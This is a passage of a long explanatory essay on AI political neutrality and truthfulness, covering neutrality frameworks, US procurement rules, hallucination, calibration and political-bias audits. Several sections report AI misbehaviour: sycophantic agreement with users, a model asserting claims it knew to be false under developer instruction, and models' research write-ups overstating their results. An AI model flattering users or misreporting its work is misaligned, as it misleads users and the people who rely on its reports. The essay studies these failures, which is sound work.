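| Minimal (the default) | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Argue the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argue the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Give each side a short paragraph | 0.68 | 0.69 |

A maker's influence doesn't make an answer wrong, since nearly any sensible set of choices would produce an AI that says ethanol boils at 78 °C. It is more useful to ask whether a different reasonable choice would have changed the answer, as it could on abortion, where it might reverse the conclusion.

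### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that no AI system can fully achieve it, because neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance, the midpoint between left and right is also a political position, and staying silent helps whichever side is already stronger. Training also makes neutrality harder, since the people who write and rate the text have political leanings. A model that picks its words with some randomness can also be balanced on average but favour one side in a particular answer.

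These arguments rule out neutrality between all possible values, but a chatbot can still treat two candidates for mayor alike. Fisher and colleagues accept that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", a phrase they take from the philosopher Joseph Raz, and describe eight ways to approximate it:

| Technique | Applies to | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | One answer | The chatbot declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
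| Avoidance | One answer | It gives related facts without answering | A bare fact can look like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | One answer | It sets out all reasonable views | Long answers, and someone has to define "reasonable" |
| Output transparency | One answer | It gives a biased answer and labels the bias | The answer can still do harm |
| Uniform neutrality | One system | It treats all users and comparable topics alike | It ignores individual needs |
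| Reflective neutrality | One system | It mirrors each user's leaning | It reinforces what users already believe |
| System transparency | One system | The maker publishes the system's known biases | The biases remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | All systems | Users choose among systems with different leanings | Contradictory answers can confuse people |

Some of these techniques contradict one another. Uniform neutrality gives a restaurant owner and a union organiser the same answer about the minimum wage, while reflective neutrality gives each an answer that leans their way, which is hard to tell apart from flattery. Transparency alone may not protect users either. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which biased models influenced people's political decisions even when people knew about the bias.

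Someone also has to decide where neutrality should apply. Fisher and colleagues turned 48 statements based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions, and treated a direct answer as the right response. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, instead gave several perspectives 68.8% of the time and avoided the question 16.7% of the time. Those responses count as failures only if human rights aren't open to debate. The researchers had good reasons to think they aren't, but that is a judgement about values.

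### Maximum equal approval

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes a rule for choosing an answer to a controversial question. Under this rule, which Stray calls maximum equal approval, a chatbot should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side accept as fairly including their view, with the same percentage accepting it on both sides.

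Suppose surveys produce these figures for three answers:

| Answer | Side A approves | Side B approves | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Careful | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| Vague | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

The rule first discards any answer if another has higher approval on one side and at least equal approval on the other. This removes the vague answer, because the careful one has higher approval on both sides. The rule then picks the answer with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval rates, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|, which is the careful one. If the sides are equally large, a method that just counted approving people would have chosen the one-sided answer, because its average approval is 60%, compared with 59% for the careful answer.

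Choosing the answer with the smallest gap in approval can give odd results when few answers are available. If 90% of side A and 60% of side B approve of one answer, and 58% and 61% approve of another, the rule picks the second, which lowers side A's approval by 32 points and raises side B's by one. Maximising the lower of the two rates would pick the first. Stray and colleagues show that the two methods agree whenever one of the remaining answers has exactly equal approval from both sides, and they found that the choice of method made little difference in their data.

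Their survey suggests that the rule is workable. On all 20 issues, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides, which is modest approval on a scale where 0.5 is the midpoint and 0.75 means "agree". The answer with a short paragraph for each side was the best under the rule on 60% of the issues. On average, its approval was less than 10% lower than that of an answer that argued only for the rater's side. On abortion, though, it was 26% lower among conservatives, which Stray and colleagues attribute to disapproval of including the other side at all.

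Participants also rated an answer that argued only for their own side about as fair as the balanced one. People apparently aren't good at noticing unfairness to their opponents, which is a good reason to ask both sides.

### Who counts as a side, and false balance

The result depends on which positions count as sides. Stray would include those that many people hold. Stray and colleagues suggest finding them in opinion data, with a method that guarantees representation to any like-minded group of at least *n*/*k* people, where *n* is the population and *k* is the number of positions an answer has room for. If an answer has room for four positions, a like-minded quarter of the population is guaranteed one, but a group of 10% is not. Because the method counts people instead of weighing arguments, the right answer could differ between countries. Stray also warns that an adversary could manipulate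 training data to make a position seem more popular than it is.

Equal approval may be unfair when one side holds most of the power, because treating both sides alike can leave the imbalance in place. Stray and colleagues reply that the rule gives small groups more weight than their numbers alone would. But this helps a small, powerful group as much as it helps a weak minority.

False balance is a more serious problem. Suppose an accurate answer about whether a vaccine works gets 90% approval from one side and 20% from the other, while a vague answer gets 55% from both. The rule selects the vague answer, however strong the evidence for the accurate one. Stray and colleagues limit their test to questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, and exclude factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. They expect people to object to misleading arguments, which would make approved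 answers more accurate, but they leave testing this to future research.

Stray uses the shape of the earth as an extreme case. He thinks constant hedging about it would be tiresome, but that a chatbot should give a flat-earther the best arguments for a flat earth, in the hope that those for a round earth will prove more convincing. The evidence would be the same for everyone, but the space given to each side would depend on who was asking.

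### Wikipedia and Grokipedia

Stray presents his rule as a numerical version of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy. The test in that policy is whether editors can write an article so that all the major participants in a dispute "agree that their views are presented accurately", even if they still disagree with each other.

Wikipedia differs from maximum equal approval because its editors give a view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, regardless of how many people hold it. Flat-earthers therefore have little influence on the article about the Earth. This prevents much false balance, but people then argue about which sources are reliable. Musk has accused Wikipedia of being "controlled by far-left activists", according to The Ticker, a student newspaper in New York.

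In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia with almost a million AI-written entries, which Musk said was meant to remove the ideological biases of human writing. The Ticker found that it differed most clearly from Wikipedia in its biography of President Trump. Wikipedia often details his most controversial statements, while Grokipedia tends to omit his wording and focus on legislation. Every sentence in both articles could be true, so the comparison doesn't show which is fairer. But a machine-written article still involves choosing what to include. Wikipedia's editors argue about that choice in public, while xAI controls the system that makes it for Grokipedia.

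### US rules on neutral AI

Governments can influence makers' choices through what they buy. President Trump's July order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" forbids manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). One of the order's examples, a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in images, resembles the Gemini case.

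The order also allows something close to Harding's remedy. Developers may build in ideological judgments if users ask for them or can readily see them, and companies can meet the visibility requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt.

Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued the detailed guidance that December in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI". Vendors must supply at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of essential information about the model, resources for users and a way to report violations. Agencies can ask for more, including the results of bias tests. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules.

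The General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency, then drafted a contract clause. The March 2026 draft named DEI as a dogma, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). A later draft covered ideological dogma in general. It listed ways to introduce such content, including training data selection, fine-tuning and system prompts, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*.

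The final version of the GSA's AI contract clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It covers any purchase, including office software, in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, from the law firm Wiley). The clause no longer bans partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time.

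Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what that phrase meant (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, said the changes reflected how unworkable the original requirement was. But the order still binds agencies. In a memo dated 20 October, the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance was mandatory and gave them template contract language (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

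### Developers' own standards

Developers have set their own standards while under this pressure. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic highlighted its neutrality as the administration intensified its campaign against "woke AI". Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets the standard of treating opposing political viewpoints with "equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". Anthropic tests this by giving a model paired requests from opposing sides and having another model grade the replies. The score depends partly on which model does the grading. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes two grader models that seemed to weigh the same instructions differently, with Claude placing more emphasis on whether the paired replies were comparable in substance and presentation.

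OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed 30% less bias than earlier ones, and estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed any sign of political bias. That percentage covers all responses, including recipes and computer code. If one response in 100 were about politics, almost 1% of political answers could still be biased. Stray and colleagues object that company tests consider only the American left–right divide, don't use human ratings and don't rigorously define terms such as "bias" and "neutral".

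### When truth and neutrality conflict

A chatbot can be both "truth-seeking" and "neutral" if neutrality means applying the same standards of evidence to both sides, but it may not be able to if neutrality means agreeing with both sides equally often. Suppose two parties disagree on nine factual questions, and the evidence supports one party on six and the other on three. An accurate chatbot will agree with the first party twice as often. A test that requires equal agreement would count this as slant, and the chatbot could pass only if its developer made some answers less accurate. Fisher and colleagues similarly warn that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so a developer who pursues neutrality may have to include misinformation.

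The US order could create a conflict of this kind. It lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it associates with DEI. But it is a factual question whether employers treat otherwise identical applications differently when the names suggest different races, and researchers test this by sending out matched résumés. A truthful chatbot has to report the results even if they support a concept on the list. It also has to report a careful study finding that a diversity programme had no effect, even if the programme's supporters object.

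When asked whether to raise the minimum wage, a chatbot can report the employment estimates according to the strength of the evidence, then describe how each side weighs lost jobs against higher pay for those who keep theirs. Equal approval from both sides is a reasonable goal for the description of values. If a developer also applied that goal to the estimates, the chatbot could score better by leaving out a result that one side disliked.

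## Whether training rewards truth or what people say

On the aggregation view, AI answers only summarise what people have written and preferred, so chatbots should repeat popular errors and never go beyond what people already know. On the reporting view, a well-trained system should be right about many things that most people get wrong, and it may answer questions nobody has answered before. Popular errors and new discoveries are therefore better tests of the two views than ethanol's boiling point, where the popular answer is also the true one. The result may also differ between stages of training, since text prediction, human-feedback training and training on checkable tasks each reward something different.

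### Popular misconceptions

The best early evidence for the aggregation view came from models that had learned mainly by predicting text. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested such models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The best model tested, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, avoided false statements on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. "No comment" counted as truthful, and only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, against 87% of the person's.

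Larger models were generally less truthful. When Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The aggregation view predicts this, because a larger model imitates its training text more closely, including its superstitions. But the 58% figure doesn't measure general accuracy, because Lin and colleagues selected 437 of the questions by discarding those that GPT-3 consistently got right.

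Newer models no longer show this pattern. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* introduces a version of the test with two options per question. It reports that the most capable models now often score highest, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model tested, probably performed close to human level. Even models trained only on text prediction seem to improve with size, but they still score well below chatbots of similar general ability. This suggests that post-training makes models more truthful.

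High scores on this test are weaker evidence than they look. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) built a simple classifier that used six features of each answer, such as its length and number of negative words, without access to the questions. It told right answers from wrong ones 69% of the time. True answers about misconceptions often deny something, so a system can score well by favouring denials. The researchers then prepared 131 new pairs of answers in which the false one had the features typical of true ones, and the classifier got every pair wrong.

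A model that had only learned to deny things would also reject true statements. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes a test for this. Under its scoring guide, a model fails severely if it is asked when John F. Kennedy was assassinated and replies that he wasn't. To do well on both kinds of test, a model has to tell true claims from false ones.

Recent models also do well on other misconceptions. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (Koopman and Zuccon, 2025) tested four models on 50 myths, such as the claim that we use only 10% of our brains. The models accepted 8% to 24% of them, while the human results used for comparison were 51% and 63%. *BrainBench* (2026) includes questions that invite naive mistakes about physics. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got 40% of these right, and Claude Opus 4.6 got 93%.

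*When Machines Get It Wrong* (Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel, 2026) reports that AI models made more errors about autism than people did, but the comparison is unreliable. The study tested 178 people in Spain and three models available in May 2025 on 28 statements, and it reports error rates of 36.2% for the people and 44.8% for the models. Its figures for individual statements imply that the people's error rate was only about 24%, and it gives no such figures for the models. The paper also reports that the models did better on widely debunked claims, such as that screen use causes autism, than on claims about autistic people's emotions. If that result holds up, it fits the aggregation view well.

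The aggregation view is also compatible with models being more accurate than the public. Koopman and Zuccon suggest that the models may have seen more text refuting the myths than supporting them. In a mixture that weights authors by how much they write, a few psychologists who keep debunking a myth can outweigh millions of people who believe it but never write about it. The results do rule out a cruder version of the view, that a chatbot's answers match what the public believes.

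Models also learn to argue for false claims. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that models allowed to lie could substantially raise or lower people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the truth had no consistent advantage. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. So a model's training text gives it material for both sides, and post-training and instructions strongly affect which side it presents.

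### Falsehoods that nobody wrote

Some false answers aren't popular errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn, and probably no one had ever written that it was on any of those dates.

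Kalai and colleagues proved that text prediction leads to such errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. They compare writing a true statement with the easier job of recognising one. Suppose we mix true statements with an equal number of false ones and sort them by whether the model gives them a high or low probability. Then, approximately,

share of false statements the model writes ≥ 2 × share it sorts wrongly

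The full formula subtracts two terms, which are small when each question has many possible wrong answers and the model is well calibrated. For spelling, the model has learned the pattern and sorts nearly everything correctly, so the formula allows an error rate near zero. For the birthday of someone it has never read about, the model can only guess whether a date is right, so it sorts about 50% wrongly, and nearly every date it writes will be false.

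The share of facts that appear only once in the training text gives an estimate of how often a model will get facts of that kind wrong. Suppose the text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are of people whose birthday appears nowhere else. A method that goes back to Alan Turing then estimates that about 20% of further mentions would be of people whose birthdays weren't in the text. The model has no information about these birthdays, so it will guess the right date about once in 365 tries. Its error rate on birthdays should therefore be at least about 20%.

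This applies to models that imitate the overall pattern of their text, including how often people state a date instead of saying they don't know it. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of answers with a calculator attached would never make anything up if it responded "I don't know" to every question it couldn't answer that way. Whether a chatbot invents birthdays therefore depends on what later training rewards.

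These errors don't fit either view well, because an invented birthday is neither a fact nor a summary of what anyone thinks. A user also can't spot it by asking whether the claim is a well-known myth.

### Whether models represent truth internally

Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that nothing inside a language model separates a true continuation from a false one. Researchers can test this with a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity as it processes a statement to estimate whether the statement is true.

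Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, trained three kinds of probe on thousands of uncontroversial claims, half of them false. For example, the true claim that *2001: A Space Odyssey* is a 1968 science fiction film was paired with the false claim that it is a romantic comedy. The probes were right 94% to 99% of the time on new statements of this kind. So something inside the model separates plain truths from plain falsehoods, although the probes don't show whether the model uses it when choosing its words. The result fits both the reporting and aggregation views. Almost everyone who writes about the film calls it science fiction, so a probe that detected what people generally accept would do just as well.

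The results were different for disputed claims. Kozlowski and colleagues told the model to respond as an American liberal Democrat or conservative Republican, and used the same probes on 360 statements about topics such as election integrity and the Covid-19 pandemic. For claims that liberals tend to endorse, one probe's median estimate of the probability that a claim was true was 86% with no persona, 98% with the liberal persona and below 50% with the conservative one. The probes' accuracy on plain facts mostly stayed high, although one probe's fell from 97% to 88% with the conservative persona.

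The probes still classified many conservative claims as untrue under the conservative persona, and the model rarely denied climate change. Kozlowski and colleagues also cite work by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues in which readings of factuality flipped during a conversation as the model took on a role. One possible explanation is that models represent what the speaker would consider true, which for settled facts is nearly always what is true.

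The models in this study had between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters, so the leading chatbots may behave differently. Still, a probe that works on claims about films and boiling points may not work on claims about the minimum wage. An economist can't use the probe to determine which party is right if its reading changes when the model adopts a party's outlook.

### What post-training does to confidence

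Training a model to predict text encourages calibration, because the penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Human-feedback training instead rewards the answers raters prefer, and raters may prefer a definite date to "sometime in autumn".

GPT-4 became less well calibrated after post-training, according to OpenAI's 2023 report. Before post-training, the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, with an expected calibration error of 0.007. Afterwards the error was 0.074, about ten times as large. GPT-4 is now old, and these figures are based on the probabilities it gave to options A to D, which chatbot users don't normally see. The confidence expressed in the wording they do see can be much further off, as it sometimes was in the tests by Ulmer and colleagues, where the error also depended heavily on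 the subject and the conversation.

Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. They examined ten popular ones and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", which makes guessing the best strategy, while the tenth gives partial credit. They propose that each question state a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

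*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. Suppose a model is 80% sure of an answer. At a threshold of 0.5, the penalty for a mistake is 1 point, and answering earns 0.6 points on average. At 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, and answering loses 1 point on average, so the model should respond "I don't know".

This argument explains why guessing pays, but not how much of the problem the tests cause. Companies can also penalise wrong answers in their own training without waiting for public tests to change. Some progress has already happened. OpenAI measured errors in real ChatGPT conversations with web browsing switched on:

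| Model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

GPT-5-thinking made about a third as many false claims as GPT-4o and at least as many correct ones. GPT-5-main reduced false claims by less, and it also made fewer correct claims.

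Models can also learn to abstain. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a set of deliberately hard questions in 12 languages. The model replied that it was unsure on 55.2% of them and gave a wrong answer on 12.1%. The summary calls this well calibrated, which seems generous, since more than a quarter of the answers the model gave were wrong. Newer models don't always abstain more. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without web search, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

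### Sycophancy

Human-feedback training can also reward sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Suppose that being right adds 1 point to an answer's score in the reward model, and agreeing with the user adds 1.5. Under the usual formula for comparing scores, a wrong answer that agrees will beat a right one that disagrees about 62% of the time. If raters can easily check the answer, being right might add 4 points instead, and the wrong answer would win only about 8% of the time. We should therefore expect less sycophancy on questions that are easy to check, such as those about ethanol, than on questions that are hard to check, such as those about the minimum wage.

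In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. OpenAI later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

In their 2025 tests, Koopman and Zuccon found that models generally accepted the most psychological myths when the user began with "I truly believe" and the fewest when the user claimed to be very sceptical. Adding a passage that argued for the myth had a large effect on most models. Llama 3.3 then accepted 65% of the myths, Gemini 2.5 Flash 51% and GPT-4o 41%, but Llama 4 only 4%. With a passage arguing against the myth, GPT-4o accepted 8% and the others none. Adding an ordinary web page usually helped, and it made the user's stated opinion matter less. So the same model can give a believer and a sceptic different answers to the same factual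 question, although a good source can reduce the difference.

Newer models are better at contradicting users. *BrainBench* includes questions that contain a false assumption, which a sycophantic model would accept. GPT-4o Mini handled 7% of them correctly, while the best Claude models handled all of them correctly. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. But Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed developers' instructions to assert claims it knew to be false, if it judged them fairly harmless.

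Sycophancy supports the part of the aggregation view about what people prefer. But a sycophantic answer isn't a good summary of opinion, because it gives extra weight to the view of the person asking.

### Results that no human had

Training on checkable tasks rewards an answer for passing a test, regardless of what people think of it. This training has coincided with rapid progress in mathematics. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, and has helped solve long-standing open problems.

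In October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refuted two standard assumptions in computer science. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. A simple method takes about *n*² steps, and the assumption was that no method could lower the exponent 2. The other assumption was that no method could lower the exponent 3 for finding the shortest routes between every pair of *n* points in a network. The paper lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Vassilevska Williams wrote in a note that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and that she and Alman simplified and strengthened it.

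The practical gain is tiny. For a list of a million numbers, *n*² and *n*^1.9992 differ by only about 1%. But the result is hard to reconcile with the aggregation view, because the model proved that these exponents could be lowered, whereas summarizing the existing literature would have led it to answer that they probably couldn't.

In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. The conjecture said that any smooth space matching the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously must also match it smoothly, without creases or corners. The model's six papers construct "exotic" spheres that match the ordinary one continuously but not smoothly. The main result has a proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

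The proofs show that the complete training process can produce true answers that no person already had, which is consistent with the reporting view but not with a strict aggregation view. They don't show how much each kind of training contributed, because these models went through several.

### What a machine-checked proof leaves to trust

A proof in Lean consists of small steps, each of which must follow from earlier steps, definitions or axioms by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if one fails. The result doesn't depend on the author's reputation or motives, so the kernel can check a language model's proof even if the model is indifferent to truth, as the critics who call its output bullshit argue.

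People still have to trust the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs. A bug in it could let an invalid proof through, but the kernel is short enough for experts to inspect, and they can run the proof through a second checker written by someone else. People also have to accept the axioms a proof uses, which Lean can list.

The statement of the theorem needs more care. Suppose someone tries to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the definition of "prime" accidentally includes every odd number. Lean will accept a very short proof, since any even number is 1 plus an odd number, but the result won't establish anything about real primes. For the four-dimensional spheres, mathematicians likewise have to confirm that Lean's definitions of "smooth" and "sphere" match the ones they use. That takes expertise, but it is far less work than checking every step of the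 proof.

Most tests are easier to fool than a proof checker. If a test suite runs a date-sorting program on five lists, a program that has memorised the five correct outputs will pass, then fail on a sixth list. Training on such tests rewards truth only to the extent that passing them requires it.

### Where no checker exists

A model that does well on checkable tasks won't necessarily describe its work honestly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results, which would have misled a reader who didn't have Epoch's measurements.

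In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a July 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had first studied those questions rejected both results. The test was very small, and models have improved since. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra makes fewer misleading claims about its own abilities than GPT-5.6 Sol. That is encouraging, but a model can describe its abilities accurately and still exaggerate what an experiment found.

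In their November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Differences in training could help explain it. A proof checker can mark millions of attempts without tiring or being swayed by flattery, while judging a research plan takes an expert's time, and experts disagree.

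For many questions, a program can check only part of the answer. When a chatbot estimates how many jobs a minimum wage rise will eliminate, a program can check the calculation but not whether the chatbot chose the right towns to compare. Training on checkable tasks could make a model excellent at the calculation while it still chooses towns the way most papers do, or the way its raters liked.

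## Whose political and cultural views AI answers carry

Researchers can find out whose views a chatbot's answers resemble, even where no program can check the answers. Their findings seem to conflict. In 2026, one audit found that OpenAI's model argued mostly from the left, and another found that it mostly wrote balanced text.

### Giving a model an opinion survey

The simplest method is to put survey questions to a model and compare its answers with those of different groups of people. Suppose a survey asks whether the minimum wage should rise. A researcher can ask the model many times and count its answers, or read off the probability it gives to each option. With invented numbers, the result might be:

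| | Strongly oppose | Oppose | Support | Strongly support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0% | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Democrats | 5% | 10% | 35% | 50% |
| Republicans | 35% | 40% | 20% | 5% |

To compare two rows, one works out how many steps along the scale the average answer would have to move to turn one row into the other. That distance is 0.30 steps between the model and Democrats and 1.25 between the model and Republicans. The largest possible distance is 3, so

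alignment = 1 − distance / (number of options − 1)

gives 0.90 for Democrats and 0.58 for Republicans.

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues used this measure to compare models' answers to about 1,500 Pew Research Center survey questions with those of 60 groups of Americans. The models differed from the US public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ from each other on climate change. Training on human feedback had moved models toward the views of liberal and well-educated people. In the same year, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic used a related measure on international survey questions. Their model's answers were most like those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Telling the model to answer as someone from another country changed its answers, but sometimes toward a stereotype.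 Companies have long since replaced the models in both studies, so the scores are now less useful than the method.

The method penalises a model for being consistent. If the model in the table always answered "support", its alignment with Democrats would fall from 0.90 to 0.77, even though it would be no more conservative. A low score can mean that a model's views are unusual, or just that it gives the same common answer every time, while people's answers vary.

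Suyash Fulay and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which are used in human-feedback training, to prefer true statements to false ones, and found that the models also came to prefer left-leaning political statements to right-leaning ones. This might be because the left was correct about more of the facts in question, or because the true statements in the training data shared some feature with left-leaning writing. A political score alone can't distinguish these explanations.

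Survey questions also force models to make a choice that users rarely ask for. Paul Röttger and colleagues showed in 2024 that models gave different answers to a popular political quiz when they could reply freely, and that rewording a statement could change the answer. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, which uses such quizzes, calls them an "imperfect proxy" that oversimplifies people's views. A single left–right score can also hide that a model is conservative on taxes and progressive on gender. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) concludes that tests with one axis are insufficient. A Danish team that put statements from candidate quizzes to several models in early 2026 used two axes, one for economics and one for freedom and authority (University of Copenhagen's *Researchers*, 2026).

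### Slant as readers perceive it

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured political slant by asking more than 10,000 Americans to rate the answers that 24 models from eight companies gave to 30 political questions, according to Harrison (2025) in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*. On 18 of the questions, readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw one in the models from seven of the eight companies.

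The Democrats' ratings are the stronger evidence of a left slant. The survey by Stray and colleagues suggested that people are poor at noticing unfairness to their opponents, so a Democrat who reports a left slant is probably not just being partisan.

Readers perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that in Google's. xAI's models came second, despite the company's promise of unbiased output. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, readers found the answers less biased and trusted them more.

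Perceptions are a limited measure. Hall acknowledges that the answers users see as neutral may not be the correct ones. Readers also can't notice that an answer leaves out the best argument for a view if they have never heard that argument.

### Three audits from 2026

Schaul (2026) asked newer models more than two dozen political questions for The Washington Post's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, limiting each answer to 30 words. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. For example, it favoured abolishing the electoral college and raising taxes on the wealthy. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

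The results for Grok and Arya count against a simple version of the standpoint view, in which the company decides what the model says. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but still gave wholly left-leaning ones more often. Arya, which the right-wing site Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. Something in the training text or the ratings seems to pull models to the left, though Gemini's results suggest that a company can counteract it.

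Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, studied six models before Sweden's September election. They asked each model to complete 77 writing tasks, such as essays, speeches and social media posts, on each of 107 policy proposals. Each request had a neutral, a positive and a negative version, for a total of 148,302 prompts. Given the neutral prompts, OpenAI's GPT wrote mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 proposals, and Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles. Grok differed most, especially on migration, crime and gender. For instance, it tended to support requiring health and school staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five were close to neutral on average.

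All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, but no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents this as a finding that most models are near the centre, but the evidence for that is weaker than the headline suggests. Bruinsma and colleagues scored a balanced text as 0 but gave each party −2, −1, +1 or +2 on each proposal, never 0. A model that wrote only balanced texts would therefore be closest to the party with the mildest positions, whatever that party's politics. This probably explains part of GPT's result.

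Unlike both audits, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, included what a chatbot remembers about its user. In the last days before the US midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races let researchers send election questions through the users' accounts. The researchers sent each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. Because ChatGPT's answers vary even when the settings stay the same, the difference between the two memory-off answers showed how much variation to expect by chance.

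In preliminary results, memory moved answers toward the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. If slant follows a bell curve, this small shift would move a typical answer from the middle of the range to about the 54th percentile. The answers differed in emphasis but not substantially in sources or tone, and only 2 of 576 replies to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright. An audit that averaged over equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans could miss the effect because the two shifts would cancel out.

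The three audits differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Schaul | Bruinsma and colleagues | Center for Information Technology Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | United States | Sweden | United States |
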